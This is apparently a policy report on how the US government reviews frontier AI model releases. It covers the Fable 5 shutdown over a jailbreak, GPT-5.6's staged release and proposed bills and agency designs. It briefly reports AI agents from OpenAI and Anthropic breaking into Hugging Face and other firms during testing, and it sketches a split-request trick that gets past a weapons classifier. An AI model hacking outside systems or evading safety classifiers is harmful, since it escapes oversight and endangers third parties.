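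Fable 5 remained unavailable when Mythos 5 returned, although Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who had access, since they could approve each user of Mythos 5 but not each member of the public who would use Fable 5.

To bring back Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier does so in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers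 thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the department stopped the model.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, so reports of the shutdown's length vary between 18 and 19 days. In a post on X reported by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. According to the Atlantic Council, he also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organizations could use Mythos 5.

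This settlement looks much like a CFIUS mitigation agreement, except in what the company gets. A cleared buyer receives safe harbor under published rules, while Anthropic had a letter from an official who had written four days earlier that he could re-evaluate the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane's analysis of the withdrawal, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), concluded that the immediate crisis had passed but the terms still needed careful scrutiny. The Atlantic Council adds that the next company has no clear guidance on what the government will ask for, because the two sides negotiated privately.

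Anthropic also offered designated officials expanded early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to help the evaluators, supply computing power for their tests and notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks.

The company also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal has four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for added capability, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher for ease if it involved little more than asking the model to fix some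 code. The companies would still have to agree on how to weigh mixed scores, and the government would have to accept the result.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, a series of three models of which Sol is the most capable, on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. It said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told officials who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group had around 20 companies. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, and called this the first time an American company had launched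 a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

OpenAI complied, but wrote in the same post that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits because it saw them as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, Sol did not reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI still gave the limits of such tests as one reason for releasing Sol in phases, so some of the caution came from the company itself.

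CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given the company approval. The public launch was on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approval process had involved Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, according to Quartz (2026).

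A White House official denied that the administration had approved anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This seems legally correct, since the government had cited no statute that would have stopped OpenAI from launching to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI was negotiating with the same Commerce Secretary who, two weeks earlier, had forced a rival's newest models off the market within hours. A company in that position risks receiving a licence letter too if it refuses a request.

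### The framework that officials kept private

A White House official told Semafor that the administration had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. The administration had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Developers that officials have not briefed must decide whether to join the voluntary programme without reading its terms.

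In September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that industry had proposed changes to an earlier draft, but that officials did not let anyone at the August meeting scan or photograph the document. Even the briefed companies have therefore been relying largely on memory.

Axios' sources said several questions remained open, including how a developer should approach the government, who would review its model and how officials would define a covered model. One source said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. That definition is far looser than the tested threshold Trump had ordered. The agencies may have such a threshold but keep it classified, in which case a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking.

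Other leaks suggest that the framework is narrow. The vetting would cover only American developers' top products and leave out cheaper AI software, according to a Politico report that Semafor summarized. On 4 August, officials told companies that open-weight models were exempt for now, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*.

The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world harm their models cause before release. This gap drew attention because OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and Anthropic had then disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Such incidents can happen while a developer is still testing a model, so a review in the last 30 days before the model goes to partners can come too late. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report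 serious incidents to regulators.

On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Section 3 of the June order names no role for Clayton's office in reviewing models. In CFIUS cases, the director supplies the threat analysis but has no vote. When Conner wrote about the framework on 13 October, it was still unclear which models it covered and who had access to it.

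### Licensing by discretion

On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026), which called the executive order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. De Mooy objects that the threshold and possible outcomes are secret, and argues that this kind of discretion depends on relationships and often on politics. For GPT-5.6, nobody had defined when the review period began, what could extend it or what would happen when it ran out.

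De Mooy also objects to the lists of approved users, which she calls industrial policy without accountability. A company on the list gets a powerful security tool weeks before competitors that may have had no chance to apply. Researchers and small firms are the least able to negotiate a place on it.

The administration's main reply is that participation is voluntary. That is true of the order's text, but it leaves open what happens to a company that declines. Anthropic's case suggests that even cooperation gives little protection. The company worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after it. Officials can answer that Anthropic did not cooperate when it mattered most, after they asked it to deal with the jailbreak. They can also argue that the restriction was necessary, since Just Security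 concedes that without broader safety rules the department may have no option but one-off private orders.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and Forlini quotes him calling the decision "baffling". A Semafor journalist defended the secrecy in a column. The column accepts that regulators do not use secret tests for medicines or cars, and that keeping the whole process secret does little for public confidence. But it argues that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does, so the reviews are mainly useful for giving officials early notice of what is coming. Knowing a model's cyber abilities in advance could help the United States attack and defend networks, and a government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. The column adds that nobody can yet certify a model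 as safe, and compares AI to early aviation, which became safe only after decades of accidents, science and regulation.

There is a strong case for keeping test methods and results secret. A published list of the attacks that the NSA tests for would show adversaries what it considers possible, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tests. These reasons don't apply to the length of a review, the possible outcomes or the criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy would let officials classify technical findings but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. The column's point about certification also weakens the case for delay, because if a review cannot show that a model is safe, officials need another reason to hold back its release after their early look.

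Outsiders may also be losing a source of independent information. Days after Trump signed the order, De Mooy writes, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Some findings still came out, since National Law Review cites a July CAISI judgment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. But without a published report on Fable 5, the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of the model's safeguards.

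The Atlantic Council thinks the administration could fix some of this quickly by itself, but it wants legislation because executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made". Anthropic also wants a law. In a statement on the night of the shutdown, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

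## What reviews of model releases have members of Congress proposed?

Several bills in Congress would replace the administration's informal reviews with statutory rules, but only a few would let officials stop a model before its release. A Senate bill from December 2024 and a House bill from November 2026 most closely resemble CFIUS review. Other proposals would require developers to accept testing or outside audits, or would let a department shut down a model in an emergency. None of these bills had become law by mid-November 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

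### A Commerce Department office with a veto

On 19 December 2024, Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. Its opening findings cite testimony from a 2023 Senate hearing that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to extreme risks from general-purpose models.

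The bill would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if people in the United States could use it, and if it was either broadly capable or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive or nuclear materials, or cyber capabilities. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training, so they would have known early whether the law applied. But the number is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Every two years, the Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to the definition based on what models could do, but these would have taken effect only if Congress adopted them.

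Romney's bill named eight agencies for the office to work with: the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Nuclear Security Administration, CISA and the NSA. Each would have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The under secretary would have decided how far to involve them in each review. A CFIUS member that disagrees with the others can force a case up to the President, but an agency overruled in the new office could not have done so.

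The office would first have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The developer would have run the test itself and sent in the results with a written notice. Officials would then have graded the results against standard rubrics and asked for any further material they needed. This would have been cheaper than testing every model from scratch, but would have relied on the developer to try hard to bring out its own model's worst behaviour.

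The test would have measured risk against a baseline of what a person could do without access to any model the bill covered. A developer could have argued that textbooks or smaller models already offered the same help, but it could not have defended its model by arguing that a rival's frontier model was equally dangerous. As frontier models improved together, developers would still have had to show that each new model had safeguards against everything beyond that baseline.

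Officials would have had 90 days from accepting the notice to complete a review, and five more days to tell the developer the result. The under secretary could have prohibited deployment after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security in one of the five areas. The developer would have received an explanation and could have asked for a new review, which would have had priority and another 90-day limit. It could also have appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would have had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The bill did not expressly let officials clear a model with conditions. But a ban, an explanation and a second review could have led, more slowly, to much the same bargaining as a CFIUS mitigation agreement.

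Romney's bill set no consequence if the office missed its deadline. Courts usually let an agency act late when a statute names no penalty for delay, so the office could probably have banned a model after the deadline. The bill also did not require developers to wait for a decision after giving notice, and it prohibited deployment only of models that the under secretary had already banned. The Commerce Secretary could have required a wait through regulations on timing, which the bill allowed. Without them, a company could have launched the day after it gave notice. Officials could still have forced it to withdraw a hosted model, but they could not have recalled published weights, even though the bill also covered open-source releases.

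Anyone who knowingly deployed a banned model would have faced up to 10 years in prison, and breaking any other rule in the bill could have brought penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill authorized $50 million for the office. It lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the bill was introduced.

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme and would require every developer of an "advanced artificial intelligence system" to take part. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a system, as well as companies that have only begun a training run.

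On request, a developer would have to give the department the system's code, training data and weights, and details of how it was built. Testers would attack the system under classified conditions, using jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expect in the real world, and then give the developer a formal report on the risks they found. Where feasible, outside experts would run their own classified assessments. No other agency would have a guaranteed role.

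A company would have to take part in the programme and supply the materials before deploying a system. But the system would not have to pass any test, so the company could legally release it the day after receiving an alarming report.

Hawley's bill could still slow a release considerably. It sets no limit on testing time or on requests for information, and a developer is out of compliance until it answers every request. Officials who disliked a system could keep asking questions, and the bill provides no appeal. The fine is at least $1 million a day, which is the daily maximum under Romney's bill, and has no upper limit.

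Hawley says the bill is meant to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would recommend a plan for permanent oversight, including standards and licensing requirements based on the test results, and would update it every year. The programme would also prepare options for managing "artificial superintelligence" if that seemed likely to arise, and the bill mentions nationalization as one of them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

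Testing before regulating would let officials learn which tests predict real harm before they had to use one to block a product. But in the meantime, Hawley's bill would give the government no authority to act on a dangerous result. It could only turn to the export laws and informal pressure that it used in June 2026. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

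### NSA review with a default clearance

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to the voluntary design of Executive Order 14409 when it came out. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* acknowledges that developers cooperated with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but warns that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". He announced a mandatory alternative, the American AI Security Act, on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

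According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other designated officials, and the NSA would carry out the reviews. Before releasing what the bill calls a "covered foundation model", a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. A substantial modification would require another review. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or, going beyond the executive order, help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

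The NSA would have 30 days for each review. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it could extend the period once, by 30 days. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government did not finish the process in time, the developer could deploy anyway.

This default clearance, like the one in export licensing, protects developers from the open-ended waiting that Hawley's bill would allow, but not from harsh terms. An NSA reviewer who was unsure on day 59 could recommend broad restrictions to keep the model from clearing by default, and the developer would have to follow them. When parties refuse CFIUS's conditions, the committee has to persuade the President to block the deal. As reported, Gottheimer's bill has no comparable step, and neither news account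 mentions a penalty or an appeal. A developer that thought a recommendation was technically mistaken might have to accept it or go to court.

An NSA review would also probably keep much of the evidence classified. Gottheimer sees the agency's access to secrets as a reason to choose it. At an event on 17 November, he argued that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is fair for weapons, since a tester without clearance may not know which details would help someone build one. It is less persuasive for ordinary software flaws, which many private security firms study every day.

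The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Intelligence Committee. On 17 November, with less than seven weeks of the Congress left, Gottheimer listed subjects for the next Congress, including critical infrastructure and accountability for rogue AI agents.

### The Senate negotiations

In September, senators with more power over the Senate calendar were working on a separate bill. They included John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Cruz's committee also holds Hawley's bill, so he has a large say in whether that bill advances.

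Under the senators' draft, developers would owe a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would apply to the most capable models and override state AI laws.

Officials usually enforce a duty of care after something has gone wrong, by asking whether the company took reasonable steps. They would use a power to block releases beforehand, based on predicted harm. Combining the two would give companies a reason to be careful even with models that officials did not stop. It could also leave a company unsure whether passing a review would protect it from a later claim of carelessness. CFIUS resolves this uncertainty for investors by granting safe harbor.

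The senators had not settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the talks as covering catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which leaves out the cyber abilities behind the June shutdown. He had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, but said in September that the committee might hold one. The senators had published no bill text by 14 September.

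### Outside auditors instead of a government review

The main bipartisan House proposal initially included no power to block a model release. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of nearly 270 pages on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

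The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a system based on public disclosure and private audits. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks. On or before the launch of a new frontier model, it would have to publish its risk assessment and the steps it had taken. It would also have to report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

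Each of these large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. CAISI would get a permanent basis in law, $100 million a year for three years, and authority to pay technical experts more than usual government salaries. For three years, states could not pass laws specifically about developing AI models.

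Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, defended that last provision, arguing that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. This concern may also explain why the sponsors left out a government veto, since a company can sell a product while it is being audited. But the audit might then not find a danger until after the product is on sale. The developer would also choose and hire its own auditor, and the draft would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. The main deterrent to careless auditing would be the risk of losing a licence.

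### Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary

Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated 22 July, less than six weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. It keeps the June draft's licensed auditors, which suggests that it grew out of that draft, and adds a power to stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the same figure as Romney's bill, 10^26 operations, and counts the computing used for later fine-tuning. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it, so extending the law to dangerous models built with less computing would require Congress to act. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor. The auditor would report at least every six months. The company would then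 have 14 days to explain how it was fixing any problems, and the auditor would have seven more to judge whether the fixes were adequate.

The bill would not require developers to get permission to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. An auditor that found such a risk to be imminent would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

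The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which could rest on a preliminary judgment and would take effect as soon as officials served it on the developer. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too immediate to wait. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. Officials would have to hand over the information they had relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order.

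A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A developer that asked for a hearing on the last possible day might not get a decision until day 40, five days before the order expired. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with secrets redacted, and send every order to Congress within three days.

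Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. Only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge, and it could set aside a final order only on ordinary administrative-law grounds, such as arbitrariness. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims.

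During the June shutdown, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The FRONTIER Act would have given it a right to the evidence and to a statement of what would end the order. The Secretary would also have had trouble making the required finding if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed only minor, known flaws. But the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and a provisional order could have covered all of it before any judge could review whether the evidence was sufficient.

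Another clause responds more directly to the June order. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But whether the clause applies depends on the government's stated reason. Lutnick's June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground and that the export laws can therefore still be used. Anthropic could reply that the real concern was a jailbreak that made cyberattacks easier, so a court might have to decide which reason was substantial.

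### A kill switch

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers over AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that developers of the most powerful models would have to be able to shut them down. The department could order a company to shut down or limit its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. CISA, which is part of the department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

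Under the bill, a company would face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the bill. The alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said no existing law guarantees that a company can turn off its own system when it malfunctions.

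Neither Romney's bill nor Gottheimer's would have required advance review of the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. Romney's would have applied only when a developer gave someone outside the company access to a model, and Gottheimer's applies before release or after a substantial modification. Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act could both have applied during the attack, but an emergency order helps only if officials learn of the emergency in time. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until about a week later.

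The two emergency bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would bar any other department from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law authorizing the restriction expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's procedure. A model that has escaped its developer's control could easily pose such a risk, so Commerce and Homeland Security could end up in court over which had the authority to stop it.

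### One model under two bills

Suppose a company called Larkfield has used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model and plans to start offering American customers hosted access to it on Tuesday 1 June 2027. In Larkfield's own tests, the model helps a trained chemist past some hard steps in making a nerve agent. A classifier blocks most requests for this kind of help, but a user who splits a request into harmless-looking pieces can get the answer. Assume that Romney's and Gottheimer's bills are both law, that the agencies have written their regulations, and that Larkfield will not launch the model until officials have answered.

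Under Romney's bill, Larkfield runs the government's test and sends in the results, and the AI Safety Review Office accepts its notice on 1 March. The review must end within 90 days, by 29 May. The reviewers compare the chemist's results with what the chemist could do using textbooks and smaller models. They conclude that the model helps the chemist too much, and on 28 May the under secretary prohibits the launch and explains why.

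Larkfield retrains the classifier to judge whole conversations instead of single messages. It asks for a second review on Monday 14 June, and the office has until 11 September to finish. The retraining closes the chemist's route to the nerve agent, but the launch could be more than three months late. Larkfield could have appealed to the Commerce Secretary instead, but an appeal would suit a company that thought the finding was wrong, and Larkfield knows its classifier has a gap.

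Under Gottheimer's bill, Larkfield gives the NSA access on the same day, 1 March. When the first 30 days run out at the end of March, the NSA's testers have found the split-request trick but want to try it on other weapons, so the agency uses its one extension, which lasts until the end of April. On 20 April the NSA recommends a classifier that reads whole conversations. Larkfield builds it, shows the NSA that it works, and launches on 1 June as planned.

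Suppose instead that the NSA is busy with two other models and the end of April passes without a decision. Larkfield would then be allowed to launch with the weak classifier, even though government testers know how to get past it. The company might fix the problem anyway, since its own tests found it too, but the law would no longer require it to. Under Romney's bill, a missed deadline would not clear the model. Larkfield could perhaps launch without breaking the law, but a ban might still follow a week later.

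The NSA's review looks faster here partly because the example assumes its testers find the problem early and recommend a simple fix. If they found it on the last day, Larkfield would still have to build and test the new classifier, and the launch could slip into the summer. Separately, both bills raise the question of whether 60 or 90 days is enough time to test a frontier model.

### How close each bill comes to CFIUS

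No bill, as published or reported, gives the President the final decision that he has in CFIUS cases. The American AI Security Act's conditions are perhaps the closest to CFIUS's, while Romney's bill involved more agencies and gave clearer power to refuse approval.

| Bill and status | Agencies | Deadline for officials | If officials are late | Power to stop a model | Likeness to CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
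| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (Romney); lapsed January 2025 | Commerce office, working with eight named agencies | 90 days, and 90 more for a second review or an appeal | No stated consequence | Under secretary can ban deployment | Close, but with no conditional clearance |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley); sent to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 | Energy | None | Not applicable | Only if the developer refuses to take part in testing | Slight |
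| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler); sent to two House committees, November 2026 | NSA reviews; Commerce writes the rules with Defense and others | 30 days, plus 30 | Developer may deploy | Deployment generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Close, but the NSA sets the terms |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar); under negotiation, September 2026 | Undecided | Not published | Not published | Government can block certain models; developer can go to court | Partial, depending on the text |
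| Great American AI Act (Trahan and Obernolte); draft for comment, June 2026 | CAISI licenses private auditors | None | Not applicable | None | Slight |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte); text dated July 2026 | Commerce | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for each final order | The order lapses | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Partial: orders can set conditions, but one department decides |
| "Kill switch" bill (Lieu and Moran); introduced July 2026 | Homeland Security, with rules from CISA | Not reported | Not reported | Homeland Security, in an emergency | Slight |

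## What review bodies have think tanks and AI companies proposed?

Outside Congress, most proposals include features of CFIUS without mentioning it. Think tanks and companies more often cite drug and aircraft regulators, and many would assign reviews to one agency instead of a committee. A few authors name CFIUS as a model, and one, a Marine Corps lawyer, worked out what an AI version would look like.

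### Proposals that name CFIUS

In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025) asked Congress to create an AI Agency inside the Commerce Department and an AI Committee that the department would chair and the agency would run. At least ten departments would have permanent seats on the committee, including Health and Human Services and Transportation, which do not sit on CFIUS. Massey, a military lawyer, was giving his own views, not those of the Marine Corps.

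The committee would assess a model's risks much as CFIUS assesses those of a deal. It would also weigh the benefits to society of publishing the model, then decide on a sliding scale how open it could be. Massey would leave an older language model such as Meta's LLaMA 1 open, but would stop publication of the code behind AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, because of the biological risks. The President could forbid a model outright only in rare cases, such as when no condition could make up for the danger. After some years an owner could apply to open a restricted model, since better defences may have made it harmless by then.

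Massey kept CFIUS's risk analysis, its mixed membership and the President's power to block, but he proposed no deadline for decisions. He also left unclear which models the committee would cover. His starting definition lists five features, including 10^26 training operations, a training cost above $100,000 and the ability to produce realistic images, audio and video. The committee would have to review many modest models if one feature were enough, but it would not cover a text-only system that excelled at cyberattacks if all five were required.

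In 2024, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, from Mitt Romney and three Senate colleagues, also listed four possible overseers, including a new interagency body that "could be modeled on" CFIUS. The others were a new agency, the Commerce Department and the Energy Department, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Framework Would Address Extreme AI Risks*. By December the group had gained a fifth senator and settled on a review office in Commerce, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office.

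The advocacy group ControlAI wants a regulator that would license frontier developers before, during and after they build a model, and it suggests placing the regulator in a "CFIUS-like coordinating body" as one option. It advises against putting the regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. Executive Order 14409 later gave the leading role to the NSA, which is both a Defense Department agency and an intelligence agency. Others have proposed a committee without the CFIUS name. *AI Action Plan* (2024), for example, proposed an interagency task force to coordinate interim safeguards that the government would impose on developers.

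### Rasser's agency

To set up Rasser's independent agency, Congress would have to create a body that can evaluate models and separately write a legal power to act on the findings. He argues that officials would resort to tools like the June export letter if the body had no power of its own, and would base restrictions on untested claims if there were no credible evaluator.

The agency's 30-day review would end with written findings validated by a third party. For an acute threat, the agency could conduct a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would check the evidence, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout.

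If the agency had existed on Friday 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, an emergency review opened that afternoon would have ended by Monday 15 June. A temporary order could have lasted until mid-July, longer than the actual restriction did. But Anthropic would have benefited in other ways, because outside experts would have examined Amazon's report and the agency could have ordered a patch while foreign customers kept their access.

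Rasser expects critics to say that industry would capture such an agency or that a President would politicize it. He replies that the June episode was already a case of capture, since one company's unvalidated claim about another company's product determined what the public could use. He would build the agency around CAISI, which he agrees is too exposed to politics today because the Commerce Secretary can fire its leaders at will. To address this, he proposes fixed terms, protected funding and mandatory written findings. The fixed terms would work only if courts let Congress limit the President's power to fire agency heads, and the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's ability to do that since 2020.

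Rasser denies that he is arguing for Anthropic's preferred policy, and he would put OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta through the same process.

### Vetting by CAISI or by private auditors

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, leaves open who should run the mandatory review it proposes. One candidate is CAISI. As a government body, it could use classified information more easily, and its authority would fit alongside that of the export control bureau in the same department. But Third Way worries that a government reviewer could be slow, and that putting release decisions in the executive branch would invite White House interference.

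The other candidate is the private auditor that CAISI would license under the Trahan and Obernolte bills. Private firms might work faster and would be more independent of the White House. But the labs they audit would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information. Third Way's main objection to the bills is that they don't require any auditor or official to decide before launch whether a model should be released to the public.

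Under either arrangement, a model that failed the review could not go on sale. Third Way wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and it would let defenders of critical infrastructure use new models first. It answers the complaint that this gives the government a veto by saying that the government already has one. It supports the charge of unequal treatment by noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no order like the one against Fable 5. Its only evidence that the two models had similar abilities is a software company's blog post, so the comparison is weak, but the worry about favouritism does not depend on that comparison.

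According to CNA, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged officials in a letter of 11 May 2026 to test upcoming models from larger developers for cyberattack and weapons capabilities, and to withhold federal contracts from companies that failed the tests. CAISI would lead the writing of the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

Tying contracts to review has a legal advantage, because the government has much more freedom over what it buys than over what Americans sell to each other. It puts strong pressure on companies that want Pentagon business but little on those that earn their money from consumers. A developer could fail the review, give up the contracts and release the model anyway, at least until Congress gave the enforcement office more power. In October the group also proposed that companies disclose how they use AI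 to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

### Repairs to the executive order

The most modest plan leaves Executive Order 14409 in place. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process could catch a mistake.

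Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are laboratories, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that outside institutions run for the government. Their agreements restrict other work, so they would not depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The deciding agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after an independent assessment.

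An assessor of this kind would be independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors several of the centres Liu names, and the NSA is part of that department, so those centres would be checking their own sponsor's work. Publishing a summary of each assessment would help, as would letting another department choose the assessor.

Her second proposal looks easier to carry out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on a company's function, so that a hospital network or water utility could see whether it qualifies for early access. The Federation had earlier backed a much larger change in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which called for an expanded "CAISI+" to lead the federal response to extreme AI risks.

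### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

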